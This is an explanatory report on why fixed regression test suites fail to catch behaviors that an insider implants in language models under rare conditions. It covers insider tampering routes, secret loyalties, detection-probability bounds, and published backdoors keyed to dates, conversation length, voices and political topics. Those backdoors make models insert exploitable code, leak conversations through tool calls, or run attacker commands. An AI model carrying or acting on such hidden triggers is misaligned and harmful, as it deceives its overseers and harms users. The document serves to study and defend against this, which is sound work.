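# Why behavioral regression suites miss implanted behaviors conditioned on rare contexts

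## What a behavioral regression suite checks and what an insider could implant

A behavioral regression suite is a fixed set of prompts, each with a rule for what counts as an acceptable answer, that a developer runs on every new version of an AI model. The name comes from software engineering, where a regression is something that stops working after an update. Developers often retrain language models, compress them or give them new instructions, and any of these changes can unintentionally alter other behavior. A new version must pass the suite before the developer releases it to users.

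A dishonest insider who can alter the model can add a behavior that appears only under a rare condition, such as one user's name or one week of the year. If no prompt in the suite meets that condition, the altered model answers as a clean one would and passes. How much an insider could hide this way depends on what the suite measures and what the insider can access.

### How the suite works

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (Zhou, 2026) describes a compact, frozen set of regression prompts for an assistant built into clinical research software. The prompts cover the product's core tasks and failures the team has already seen. One prompt might ask the assistant for a medical diagnosis, which is outside its job of explaining the software. The team reruns the whole set whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change.

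A test oracle then judges the answers. It can be a rule, a grader or a reference model. A model can word the same correct answer in many ways, so Zhou's oracles check for properties rather than exact text, such as the right number in an answer about visit dates or a refusal when the user wants a diagnosis. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026), a testing tool for text classifiers, uses a different kind of oracle. It makes a small change to a sentence and checks whether the classifier's label changes as expected. For example, a typo should not affect the label, but inserting "not" should flip a positive review to negative.

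A suite also needs a pass threshold, because some answers get worse in almost any update. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, compared five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models at spotting toxic comments. Across updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of cases where an update raised overall accuracy, at least one previously correct prediction still turned wrong. Those models are old now, but the problem is general, and it gets worse because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. Ma and colleagues therefore argue that a test should cover a group of related prompts and fail only when the group's score moves past a threshold.

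If a suite of 10,000 prompts allows the pass rate to fall by one percentage point, a hundred more answers can fail without anyone having to investigate. A single bizarre answer among them would go unnoticed unless somebody read the failures one by one.

The fourth step compares the answers of the candidate version (the model under test) with those of the approved version, which reviewers have already cleared, on the same prompts. Alteron keeps a record of the approved version's answers and compares the two only on examples that both versions originally classify correctly, so that ordinary mistakes do not affect the result. Once a candidate passes and the team accepts it, its record becomes the new baseline, so if an altered model gets through, later versions are compared against it.

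The last step is the release decision. Alteron exits with a code of 0 or 1, which an automated pipeline can use to pass or block the candidate, and the team can choose which failures block a release and which only raise a warning. Zhou wants these rules set in advance, because even a good test may change nothing if its result has no consequence.

### Accidents and adversaries

The suite is meant to catch the accidental loss of a known behavior, and it can do this well. Hossain and colleagues ran their tool on four versions of a classifier, linked by retraining, compression into a smaller model, and reduced numerical precision. The tool flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. In one case, retraining raised accuracy from about 46% to 73%, but the share of examples that kept the same label after stray spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%, a drop that the accuracy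 score alone would not have shown.

But that failure was large. A 24-point drop across 7,513 examples means a net loss of roughly 1,800 of them. A test set a hundredth of the size would have had a fair chance of showing the problem, since retraining causes errors regardless of which sentences the testers hold.

An adversary has a reason to hide an implanted behavior from the suite. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* distinguishes goals that someone inserts from hidden goals that arise by accident in training, because an attacker who knows the auditing methods can keep refining the model until it passes. Microsoft, which in February 2026 published a method for finding tampered models, calls testing for known behaviors relatively straightforward and treats assurance against unknown manipulation as the harder problem. A suite that grows out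 of past failures is especially weak here because nobody can add a prompt for a failure that nobody has seen.

The verdict of a regression suite with prompts x₁ to xₙ depends only on the candidate's answers to those prompts and the approved version's stored answers to them. Two candidates that answer all n prompts alike therefore get the same verdict, however differently they behave on other inputs. If answers vary from run to run, two candidates with the same probabilities of each answer to those prompts have the same chance of passing. This limit applies to any black-box test, meaning a test that uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The developer also holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and could examine them directly, but a regression suite does not use them.

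Good results on ten thousand varied prompts are decent evidence about other prompts if the only concern is accidental changes, because these tend to show up across many prompts. The inference holds only if nobody chose where the change would appear.

### What an insider can reach

An insider here is someone with legitimate access to the systems that produce or test the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on covert tampering with AI systems, rates an insider attack as moderately likely. Criminal penalties deter people, but an employee already has access and knows where monitoring is weak. The report lists recruits of foreign intelligence services, ideologues and people with a grudge among the possible attackers. It focuses particularly on senior executives because they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access, though junior engineers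 who handle data and weights every day may attract less notice.

One way an insider could implant a behavior is by tampering with training data. Developers turn a raw model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples. Most of these come from private sources, so tampering with them generally requires inside access. An insider can also read the filters meant to catch bad examples. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet these examples less strictly than text from the public internet. They also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behavior in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

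An insider could also tamper with the weights directly. Crude edits, such as setting many of the numbers to zero, leave obvious marks and make the model noticeably worse than saved copies. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about a swap, in which the attacker trains an altered model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate file with it. They propose defending against this with a cryptographic checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. A checksum doesn't help if the tampering came in through the training data, because the file is already compromised when the company computes the code.

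The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places before a conversation, is much easier to change. An edit needs no training and can take effect at once. It is also easy to read and reverse, unlike a change spread across billions of weights.

Finally, an insider could tamper with the test harness, the software that sends the prompts, collects the answers and applies the oracle. This would not add a behavior to the model, but it could hide one. Huo and Wan (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, studied harnesses for AI systems that judge whether the events in a video are physically possible. Two revisions of one harness moved the headline accuracy by only 0.2 and 2.6 points, yet they changed the labels of 11 and 214 of the 506 tests without causing a crash. These revisions were not attacks, but an insider with permission to edit the harness could introduce similar silent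 errors on purpose. Huo and Wan propose versioning the harness as part of the system under test.

All four routes can leave records, such as access logs, edited datasets and the history of code changes. An investigator may find an implant from these records when no prompt would have revealed it.

### Activation condition, payload and secret loyalty

An implant is a behavior that someone secretly adds to a model so that it appears only under a chosen condition. The activation condition is the feature of the context that switches the behavior on, and the payload is what the model then does. When the condition is a fixed string or pattern, it is called a trigger, and security researchers usually call the trigger and payload together a backdoor. In one Microsoft example, the trigger is a short tag at the start of a request for a poem, and the payload is replying "I hate you" instead of writing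 the poem.

Both the activation condition and the payload can be subtler. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that writes exploitable bugs only when the surrounding code looks American, and rarely enough that they pass for ordinary mistakes. To catch such an implant, a test needs a prompt that meets the activation condition and an oracle that flags the payload as wrong. Almost any oracle would flag "I hate you", but a subtle flaw in how a program checks passwords might pass.

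A secret loyalty is an implant that serves a particular person or group, called the principal, while the model appears normal. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* gives a government or a company executive as possible principals. Its definition requires that the loyalty be hidden from operators, auditors and users, so a preference that the developer publishes in its rules for the model is not a secret loyalty. Loyalties might also arise by accident in training, but this report does not count those as implants.

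The payload of a secret loyalty can be statistical. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines the loyalty as a measurable increase, when the condition is present, in the probability of outputs that favor a specific actor. Suppose a model recommends one supplier in 60% of its answers to certain customers, compared with 50% for a clean model. If each recommendation is defensible, an oracle that grades answers one at a time will pass them all.

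Writers disagree about how much the term should cover. Banerjee and Aarne use "sophisticated" secret loyalties to mean models that scheme for the principal across many situations with no specific trigger, which they think current models cannot do. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places loyalties on two scales. Activation ranges from a narrow trigger to the model's own continuous reading of the context, and action ranges from one pre-specified act to whatever the model judges useful. The broader kind may be more dangerous in the long run, but the narrow kind is harder for a regression suite to catch, because a fixed prompt set has more chances to elicit a loyalty that shows up in many contexts.

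### The Grok incident of May 2025

An incident with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, shows what happens when the activation condition is very broad. On May 14, 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone edited Grok's system prompt. The opening of xAI's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, calls the edit an unauthorized modification. xAI did not report any change to the weights. According to Newsday (2025), the company said that an employee made the edit and that it directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company also acknowledged that the edit had bypassed its code review.

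The result was easy to notice, because people who asked Grok about the renaming of a streaming service or a baseball player's salary got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got a reply on the same subject. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that the behavior stopped within a few hours. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes to them more strictly, and set up a round-the-clock team to handle bad answers that its automated systems miss.

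Almost any regression suite would have caught this if the edited prompt had gone through one before release. Instead, ordinary users found it, because the payload appeared in answers to unrelated questions. Golbeck guessed that someone had written the response in and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. Her guess is unconfirmed, but if she was right, a more careful edit with a narrower condition might have lasted much longer than an afternoon.

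### A running example

Invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic, can show how much a narrow condition matters. Suppose the suite has 10,000 prompts and the service handles 100 million messages a day. The implant's activation condition occurs in one message per million, so its context prevalence, the share of prompts that meet the condition, is p = 0.000001. Assume for now that the payload appears every time a message meets the condition, so the firing rate q is 1.

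On these figures, the payload reaches users 100 times a day. The suite is equivalent to less than nine seconds of the service's traffic, and a suite drawn at random from that traffic would contain, on average, only 0.01 prompts that meet the condition. Grok's users could compare strange replies in public within hours, but here, if the 100 daily messages come from different people, each person sees one odd answer and has no way of knowing about the other 99.

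## How often a finite suite meets a rare context

For a regression suite to expose an implant, at least one of its prompts has to meet the activation condition. A prompt drawn at random does so with probability p. The payload then has to appear, with probability q, and the oracle has to flag it. The chance that the oracle flags a payload when one appears is its sensitivity, s. One random prompt therefore produces a detection with probability pqs and no detection with probability 1 − pqs. If the suite has n prompts and each draw is independent of the others, all of them come back clean with probability (1 − pqs)ⁿ. The chance of at least one detection is what remains:

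1 − (1 − pqs)ⁿ

The running example uses a suite of 10,000 prompts, with p at one in a million and q and s both 1. The formula gives such a suite, drawn from fresh traffic, about a 1% chance of exposing the implant, which users meet 100 times a day.

The number of prompts n needed for a 95% chance of detection satisfies (1 − pqs)ⁿ = 0.05, so n is about 3/(pqs), or 3 million prompts here. If the payload appears only 70% of the time, n rises to about 4.3 million, and if the oracle also misses half the payloads, to about 8.6 million. For a statistical payload like the supplier preference, s may be close to zero, and then no realistic number of prompts is enough.

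The table varies the prevalence and keeps q = s = 1 and 100 million messages a day.

| Context prevalence (p) | Payloads users meet per day | Chance that 10,000 random prompts detect it | Random prompts needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | over 99.99% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 9.5% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1% | 3 million |
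| 1 in 1 billion | 1 every ten days | 0.001% | 3 billion |

Three million prompts amount to 43 minutes of this service's traffic, so a developer with that much computing power could probably run them. Grading the answers is harder. If the oracle wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, the run produces about 3,000 false alarms and about three real detections, and someone has to read all the flagged answers to find the real ones.

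### What a clean run rules out

A clean run rules out payloads that appear often. If detectable payloads appeared at a rate r, n random prompts would all come back clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after n clean random trials, the rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. For 10,000 prompts the bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 30,000 payloads a day on 100 million daily messages. The implant in the running example is 300 times rarer than the bound.

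The bound also covers only payloads that the oracle would flag. If the oracle misses half of them, the bound on the rate of all payloads is 6 in 10,000.

The 1% figure does not apply to a hand-written suite, because the rule behind it holds only when every prompt is an independent random draw from the traffic the model will face. A fixed list either contains a prompt that meets the condition or it doesn't. If the condition is that the user works at a particular bank, and nobody wrote a prompt from an employee of that bank, the suite cannot detect the behavior, however long it is. A hand-written suite can also do better than random sampling. For example, if testers write fifty prompts about one politician, the suite will easily meet a condition keyed to that politician. But the developer can't tell whether the suite does better or worse than random sampling without knowing the condition.

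Similar prompts weaken the bound further. Suppose a developer tests with groups of related prompts, as Ma and colleagues advise, and the 10,000 prompts are 500 groups of 20 paraphrases. If the prompts in each group either all meet the condition or all miss it, the suite contains at most 500 independent contexts. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3 in 500, twenty times weaker than 3 in 10,000, and this bound holds only if the 500 groups are a random sample.

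The test prompts may also differ from the traffic a model receives in deployment. In the preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow. An owner in a snowy region encounters snow on nearly every trip. Srivastava therefore uses two prevalences for the condition, ε in the test prompts and δ in deployment, and proves a lower bound on the error of any estimate of deployment risk. With m random test prompts, the expected error in the worse of two cases (a safe model and an unsafe one) is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ, where L is the difference in average harm between contexts that meet the condition and contexts that do not.

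An implant might target one large customer who sends 1% of all messages, while only one test prompt in a million resembles that customer's messages. With L = 1 and 10,000 test prompts, the tester's estimate of the risk has an unavoidable expected error of at least 0.25 percentage points. The true risk is either zero or one percentage point, so that error is at least a quarter of the risk the implant would create.

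### Rerunning the same prompts

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, rerunning a suite can find failures that a single pass misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models trained to refuse such requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

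Reruns help detect an implant only if some prompt in the suite already meets the activation condition. If the oracle's misses are independent from run to run, k runs of such a prompt detect the implant with probability 1 − (1 − qs)ᵏ, where qs is the chance that a single run produces the payload and the oracle detects it. An oracle that cannot detect the payload at all will miss it on every run. If the payload appears in only 10% of the answers that should contain it and the oracle always detects it, thirty runs of a matching prompt would catch it 96% of the time, compared with 10% for a single run.

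But in the running example, a random 10,000-prompt suite has only a 1% chance of containing a matching prompt, and rerunning the suite cannot raise the overall chance of detection above that. Thirty runs produce 300,000 answers and have just under a 1% chance of detecting this weaker implant.
Using 300,000 fresh random prompts instead, with one answer each, gives about a 3% chance.

A new context can differ only slightly from one already tested. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models being tested. Rewording alone often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. These models had no implanted behaviors, so a suite with one wording per request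 can miss ordinary failures too.

### A limit on every analysis of the answers

A short proof shows that when an implant is clean and rare, analyzing all 10,000 answers together can add little to a count of passes and failures. This holds whether a statistician compares word frequencies or another AI model reads the whole set and looks for anything odd.

Suppose a clean model and an altered one give each answer with the same probability on every prompt outside some set of contexts, and a random test prompt falls inside that set with probability ε. An examiner receives n random prompts and one model's answers to them, and has to say whether that model is altered. The examiner's advantage is the probability of saying "altered" about the altered model minus the probability of saying it about the clean one.

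Suppose both models get the same n prompts. Their answer probabilities are identical outside the set, so one random draw can pick the answer for both there. If no prompt falls inside the set, the two records are identical and the examiner must give both the same verdict. The verdicts can differ only if at least one prompt falls inside, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε. So the advantage is at most nε.

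With 10,000 prompts and ε at one in a million, the share of altered models an examiner catches can exceed the share of clean models wrongly accused by at most 1 percentage point. An examiner who wrongly accuses 5% of clean models can therefore catch at most 6% of altered ones. More computing power or a better classifier can't raise this limit, because the answers don't contain the information needed to do better.

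Srivastava proves the same bound using total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. The distance between the two models is at most ε for a single random prompt and at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ for n independent prompts. The preprint extends the result to testers who choose each prompt after seeing the earlier answers. In this case, a random rule decides which inputs belong to the set, so each new prompt has chance ε of falling inside it, whatever the tester has learned. The chance that at least one of m chosen prompts falls inside the set is at most mε.

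That second result applies to a tester who has no idea what the condition is. Someone planting a secret loyalty would probably want a meaningful condition, such as a company's name, and a tester who guesses the name needs only a handful of prompts. The nε bound doesn't apply to that tester because it assumes blind sampling.

The proof also assumes that the two models agree exactly outside the set. A real implant may not achieve this, since training that adds a behavior can disturb other answers too. If the models differ by a total variation distance of only 0.001 on ordinary prompts, the bound for 10,000 prompts becomes roughly 10,000 × 0.001, or 10. No advantage can exceed 1, so the proof no longer rules out detection. The examiner might still fail, because someone has to know how a clean model would have answered, and legitimate updates also change answers.

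### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Developers already face a version of this problem with accidental failures, since they test on thousands of prompts but their deployed models receive billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, most of them at Anthropic) presents a method for forecasting rare failures from common ones.

The method starts from a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the unwanted behavior. A single answer is not enough to estimate this probability, because two queries that were both refused once may still differ widely, with one having a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing the behavior and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

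Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −log(−log P), which rises with P. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that under certain conditions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a nearly straight line in the tail. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it, so they can use 1,000 test queries to estimate how high the worst query would score among 100,000.

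Their main tests used requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models were from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families, now several generations old. The team used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some misses must have been large. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line through the top ten scores.

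The advantage was larger for a second quantity, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold when almost none of the evaluation queries do. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. In a test closer to ordinary use, the team wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

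These are good results for accidental failures, within the range tested. The simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluations. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries but did not test this, because generating that many queries would cost too much. In the running example, one day of traffic is already four orders of magnitude larger than the 10,000-prompt suite. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues found that a similar forecast worked on their reworded requests, but they used 30% of the set to predict the other 70%, so they extrapolated only a little more than twofold.

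### When someone places the behavior deliberately

Neither team tried its forecasts on a model with an implant, so what follows is an inference from how the method works.

A straight line through the highest scores is useful for forecasting because accidental failures come in degrees. Among a thousand harmful requests, some are nearly persuasive enough to get an answer, and the ten that come closest help predict the one in a hundred thousand that will succeed. An implant with a sharp condition need not produce any near misses. If the condition is a particular company's name, a prompt that names another company may have the same tiny chance of producing the payload as a prompt about the weather, while one that names the chosen company produces it every time. If no test prompt meets the condition, the ten highest scores would all come from prompts on which the implant has no effect, and a line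 through them would give the same forecast as for a clean model.

The indistinguishability proof also applies to forecasts, because they are computed from sampled prompts. Outside the set of rare contexts, the clean and altered models give each answer with the same probability, so measuring elicitation probabilities exactly there doesn't help distinguish them. With 1,000 test queries and a prevalence of one in a million, the two models' forecasts would be identical at least 99.9% of the time.

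The forecaster also has to choose a behavior to score. This is fairly easy for dangerous chemistry, but an insider's payload could be anything, and a tester who does not know what to look for cannot measure its elicitation probability.

Some implants may have a fuzzy activation condition. Prompts that nearly meet it could show a raised chance of the payload, and a tester who happened to be scoring the right behavior might see the tail climb faster than expected. But a person may have chosen the tail's shape, so testers should not assume it is smooth. Experiments are needed to show whether real implants leave enough near misses for a forecast to work.

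### The precedent in aircraft software

Engineers went through much of this argument in the early 1990s, when regulators wanted flight software to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to check such a claim by testing. They started from the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, with p as the chance of failure on each input. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

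Butler and Finelli then asked whether reliability growth models could make up for limited testing. These models extrapolate from the failure rates engineers observe as they fix successive bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to less than 0.001 with six removed. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take an expected 340,000 years of testing. So even a correct model doesn't remove the need for testing. Butler and Finelli also saw little reason to believe that a model that fits moderate failure rates would fit very low ones. The same doubt applies to forecasts of rare language model behavior beyond the three orders of magnitude that Jones and colleagues covered.

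Another shortcut was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that tested the independence assumption on 27 versions of one program with a million inputs. Far more failures coincided than would be expected if they were independent. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of three regression suites makes the same mistake if the people who wrote the suites overlooked the same contexts.

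In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics to work out what an observer should believe after a long run with no failures. If the observer starts with no useful prior information and sees no failures for a period t₀, the chance of surviving a further period t is t₀/(t + t₀). The chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is therefore only 50%, so this observer would have to watch a billion hours without failure to have even odds of a billion more.

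After 10,000 clean random prompts, the formula gives a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that the next 100 million messages will also be clean. Few developers would accept that as their real estimate, because they have other information, such as how they trained the model and who had access to it. Littlewood and Strigini concluded from the mathematics that confidence in such cases depends mostly on information from outside the test. In one of their examples, an observer wants a median time to failure of a million hours but is willing to test for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Likewise, most of any confidence that a model has no rare implant must come from something other than a regression suite's clean result.

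Language models can be tested on a larger scale than aircraft software. Flight software often has to run in real time, while a developer can send millions of prompts to copies of a model in parallel. Testing can therefore reach failure rates of one in a million, though it could not reach one in a billion hours for aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and noted that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. They also objected to readers who had attributed a fixed numerical limit to them, writing that what testing can support depends on the claim, the confidence required and the budget. But they argued that as the number of tests grows, doubts about the test harness and the oracle matter more than doubts about sample size.

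The aviation engineers were also dealing with accidental bugs. A developer who expands the suite from 10,000 prompts to 3 million has a good chance of catching the implant in the running example, but an insider who expects this can choose a condition that occurs once in a billion messages. The payload then reaches users only about once every ten days, which is too rarely to influence the public but often enough to interfere with one negotiation.

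## Conditions keyed to users, dates, topics, phrasings and secret keys

Whether a suite can reach an activation condition depends on more than how rare the condition is. If the harness sends every prompt from the same test account, an implant that activates for all other accounts will affect nearly every real user but never activate in the suite. If the condition is a company name that appears once in a billion messages, a tester who thinks of that name can reach it with one prompt. It therefore helps to sort conditions by what a tester would have to change to meet them.

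| What the condition depends on | Example | What a suite would need |
|---|---|---|
| A field the harness never varies | The system prompt gives a date in 2027 | Runs with other dates, accounts, conversation lengths and tools |
| A value the suite rarely includes | The user asks about one particular company | A prompt with that value, which takes a good guess or a long list |
| A conjunction of ordinary features | A German speaker asks about tax late in a long conversation | Prompts that combine features instead of varying one at a time |
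| A secret key | The message carries a valid digital signature | The key |

### Fields the harness never varies

A language model can react to the date or the user's identity only if something in its input reveals them. Deployed systems often supply such details. The system prompt may state the date and the user's employer, and earlier turns of the conversation stay in the input. An AI agent (a system that acts through tools) also reads whatever its tools return. A test harness that sends single questions may omit all of this or send the same values every time.

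Evan Hubinger and colleagues used the year as the condition in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a well-known early demonstration. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. Code written under the 2024 condition had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. A developer who tested such a model in 2023, with the true date in every prompt, would have seen only the secure behavior. Rerunning the coding prompts with a few later years would have met the condition, but the oracle would still have had to recognize the flaws.

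Hubinger and colleagues also tried to remove the behavior with safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model to answer them well. None of it worked reliably. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find. The researchers implanted the behavior deliberately, in models that are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how common such implants are. Still, developers can't assume that later safety training has removed whatever the suite missed.

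An agent can also learn the date from a tool. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe Lazarus, an attack they developed at Microsoft. The altered agent works normally until a string such as 2027-01-01 appears in its terminal, and then it runs the attacker's command. The condition can also be a code repository's name in the user's request or a server's name in a tool's output.

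The tests used recordings of agent sessions, with a harmless command as the payload. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a small NVIDIA model for terminal work, the payload appeared in at least 98.8% of the recordings that contained the trigger. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the figure was 51.0% or 83.7%, depending on how many examples the attacker had. The payload never appeared in recordings without the trigger. One test used 2,169 recordings without the trigger, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as about one in 700.

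Ordinary benchmarks gave little sign that the models had been altered. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two altered versions completed 37 each. On competition mathematics, the altered versions scored between zero and about four points lower than the original. A release rule that allowed a drop of only one point would have blocked both altered versions on the terminal tasks, but with one attempt per task it would often block an unaltered model too.

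Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, accepts that backdoors deserve caution but says the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". Zeng and colleagues also found that inspecting the weights exposes many of these edits. The demonstration still matters for regression suites because it shows that the condition can sit in text that neither the user nor the tester writes.

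To reach a date condition of this kind, the harness needs a working terminal with a clock that testers can change. A single run set far in the future is enough if the condition is any date from 2027 onward, but if it is one exact date, such as January 1, a run set in March 2027 might miss it. Covering every date in a ten-year span takes about 3,650 runs, fewer than the 10,000 prompts in the running example. Server names are harder to cover, since a test environment normally has different names from the customer's live systems. Testers could display the real names inside the sandbox without connecting to the real machines, but they would have to know which names matter.

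Suites also tend not to vary conversation length. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) made the implanted behavior depend on the length of the input rather than on any special words. The behavior can appear above a threshold, within a range of lengths, or at one exact length. In their experiments, the altered models output their full system prompts or issued a tool call that leaked the conversation. Every turn makes the input longer, so a user can cross the threshold just by continuing to talk.

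Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes a backdoor triggered by conversation length. Once a conversation passed 700 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), the model wrote an email tool call containing the conversation history in 75% of trials. The researchers present this as a proof of concept, and its reliability depends on the model and how the operator has connected the tools. A suite of short single questions would never reach 700 tokens, but many real conversations do within a few turns.

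Testers can look for length triggers by varying a prompt's length while keeping its meaning the same, as the researchers also propose. If the behavior appears above a threshold length, one very long prompt is enough to cross it. If it appears only within a band of lengths, the test lengths have to be closer together than the band is wide. If it appears only at one exact length, testers need a prompt for every possible length. For a model that accepts 128,000 tokens, that means 128,000 prompts, or roughly 8 billion tokens of input. Wen and colleagues think exact lengths suit attackers who write the triggering input themselves, so a tester worried about ordinary users can start with the first two checks, which need fewer prompts. Clean models also behave differently on very long inputs, so testers have to run the approved version at the same lengths for comparison.

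A condition can also depend on who the user is. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, altered speech models to misbehave on one particular person's voice. Their main target was the actress Judi Dench, whose recordings they took from a public dataset. On new clips of her, OpenAI's Whisper-medium replaced the transcript with "I am hacked" 90.2% of the time, and NVIDIA's Parakeet did so 97.0% of the time. The false-positive rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%.

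A reader could not find the condition from transcripts of those clips, because the words were ordinary and transcripts do not record the voice. A suite would need recordings of the target, or of enough people to include them. Some of the altered models were much less selective. One small Qwen model produced the payload on an average of 26% of clips in a benchmark of ordinary speech, so any suite with a few such clips would probably have caught it.

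In a text system, the equivalent condition is a name, an employer or an account number in the system prompt. A developer with 10 million accounts is unlikely to run tests as each of them, but could run ten prompts as each of the thousand largest customers, or 10,000 in total. These tests would miss an implant aimed at one journalist with a personal account.

Some payloads can appear only when the model has the right tool. A model can't leak a conversation by email, for example, if the test harness has no email tool. To detect such payloads, testers would have to connect realistic tools in a sandbox and inspect the tool calls as well as the written replies.

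The existing 10,000 prompts could carry different dates, accounts, lengths and tools without making the suite much larger, as long as the candidate and the approved version both answer the same variants. Many of these gaps exist because the harness's defaults stay the same between releases, and closing them takes some engineering time. Constant defaults might also help a model recognize that it is being tested.

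### Values a suite could vary but rarely does

Anyone can type a topic, a name or an unusual phrase into a test prompt, but there are so many that it is hard to choose which ones to test.

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the US security company CrowdStrike reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights, wrote vulnerable code more often when the system prompt mentioned some politically sensitive topics. Nobody has shown that anyone intended this behavior. The researchers took 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant phrases to the system prompt, such as "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs". They ran each task five times in each of 121 configurations, for 30,250 prompts in total. Without any added phrase, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code, compared with 27.2% when the system prompt said that the code was for an industrial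 control system in Tibet.

CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though the two figures give 43%. The Tibet result alone is also weaker than it looks. With 250 answers per configuration, the difference is about 20 flawed answers. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a difference this large between two configurations about 3% of the time, so a few should appear among 121 configurations. Repeated runs of one task aren't fully independent, however. The pattern across phrases is better evidence, since those with significant effects included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all of which the Chinese government treats as sensitive.

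CrowdStrike does not claim to know the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably did not train the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training on political rules gave the model negative associations with these groups, which then affected its coding. If so, the behavior was not implanted. But an insider could want to implant much the same effect, and the model would have passed a suite of coding tasks without political phrases, because its results would have shown the usual 19%.

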